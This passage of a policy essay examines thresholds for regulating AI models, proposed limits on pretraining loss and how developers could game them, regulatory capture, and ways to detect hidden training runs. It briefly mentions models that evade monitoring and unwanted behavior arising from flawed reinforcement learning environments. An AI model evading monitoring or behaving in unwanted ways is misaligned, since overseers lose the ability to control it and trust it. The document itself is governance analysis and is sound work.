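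| Powerful internal model at a large company (5 × 10^26, 3,000 users) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No single test covers all four models. A law could cover them all by applying to any model that meets the spending test or the capability test, but a company could then narrow the law just by getting that "or" changed to "and".

### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring something else. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

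loss = −(1/N) × sum of log(probability of each correct token)

N is the number of tokens, and a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

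Loss falls when training methods improve, even if the developer uses no more operations, so a limit on loss would catch some of the efficient models that a compute threshold misses.

In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, including that it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index.

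| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored higher.

Companies could also game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter "Z" has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice such a crude change, though subtler changes would be harder to judge.

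Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unwanted behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

He suggested also tracking the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would cover more of what makes a model dangerous, but developers can game a capability score too. A loss limit would spare developers that get most of their progress from reinforcement learning, while a limit on capability scores would favor developers whose models do worse on the chosen tests than in real work.

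Even the unit of measurement can favor one company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 130 tokens has an average loss of 0.77, and the one that splits it into 170 has an average of 0.59. An unadjusted limit would stop the second model first. OpenAI staff replied that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy, and Pachocki had already listed comparisons between companies as a difficulty. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to slow a rival, but the example shows how much a technical detail could benefit one company.

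These would be voluntary limits for now. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the idea to the companies' promise under the White House Accord to develop safety standards. A measure that companies agree on among themselves could become the official one before anyone independent has examined it. Larsen and colleagues supported even a simple loss limit, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki hadn't named a third party.

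### What research on capture has found

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the industry they regulate. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering officials toward some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews show how experts think companies exert influence, but they can't show how often that influence changes a rule.

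*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI. The technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American federal requests about AI and used language models to help extract and classify the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers concluded that there was little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone.

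This is good evidence about written comments, but the study measured what people cited, not what agencies did with it. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier work that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. A company that can meet officials in private has less need to cite evidence in its public comment.

### Safeguards on influence

Publishing written submissions is cheap and already works reasonably well. Tran and colleagues could study federal comments because agencies post most of them online, and Germany's lobby register revealed Microsoft's request for a higher EU threshold. American disclosure forms are much less useful. A better register would list the clause, the change requested and any meetings about it. Companies could redact trade secrets, but not the request itself.

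Rule-makers should pay more attention to meetings than to written comments. While the EU's code was being drafted, companies had their own workshops, and some reportedly saw late drafts that others didn't. Regulators need to ask developers how a rule would work in practice, but they can also offer critics the same kind of workshop, publish minutes, and release each draft to everyone on the same day.

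An agency also needs technical staff who can check what companies tell it. The JRC assembled outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to study how to classify models under the AI Act. Erben and colleagues proposed regular reviews of the compute threshold, while other experts studied capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach. Officials who have several independent opinions depend less on whichever company sends the most detailed paper. But technical staff are expensive to hire, and AI companies can usually pay them more.

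### Dividing effort between hidden runs and definitions

An authority with limited staff has to choose between looking for hidden training runs and defending its definitions. Suppose 20 models are above a threshold, and a proposed counting rule that would exempt five of them has a 20% chance of adoption. The authority would then lose oversight of one model on average. If each of the 20 has a 0.5% chance of being concealed by its developer, the authority would lose an average of only 0.1 models to concealment. With these invented figures, it should spend most of its effort defending its definitions.

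The balance changes if the rule is burdensome enough to make hiding models attractive. Under a cap on training, each model might have a 10% chance of being concealed, for an expected loss of two models. The hidden models would probably also be the more dangerous ones, because developers would have the strongest reason to hide those.

For today's reporting duties, rule-makers would probably do better to work through disputes over how to count compute and estimate how many models each proposed change would exempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending much more compute when the model answers questions. No existing compute threshold imposes duties based on the compute used to answer questions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost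 and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends regularly updating the counting standards along with the thresholds, which would give officials a chance to close such gaps.

Rule-makers should still put some effort into detection, because there is so little of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU AI Act nor Biden's revoked executive order had created an independent technical way to verify reported compute or find undisclosed training runs. Erben and colleagues discuss monitoring large computing clusters, protecting whistleblowers, and comparing two estimates of the same run's compute.

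A small staff could make this comparison. Suppose a developer reports a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula. Its records show that 20,000 chips ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the reported amount. There may be an innocent reason, such as failed experiments on the same chips, but the authority would know to ask about the difference.

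Whistleblower protection also imposes little burden, if the law has the right scope. Weil and colleagues wanted it to cover reports of serious public risks even when the company has broken neither the law nor its own policies. If protection depended on a breach of company policy, companies would have a reason to write weaker policies.

Staff who can reconstruct a training run from chip records can also judge companies' claims that some kind of compute is impossible to measure, such as Microsoft's claim about the compute used to generate the synthetic data that developers keep. These staff take time to hire and train, so a legislature that plans to replace a reporting duty with a cap should fund them before the cap takes effect.
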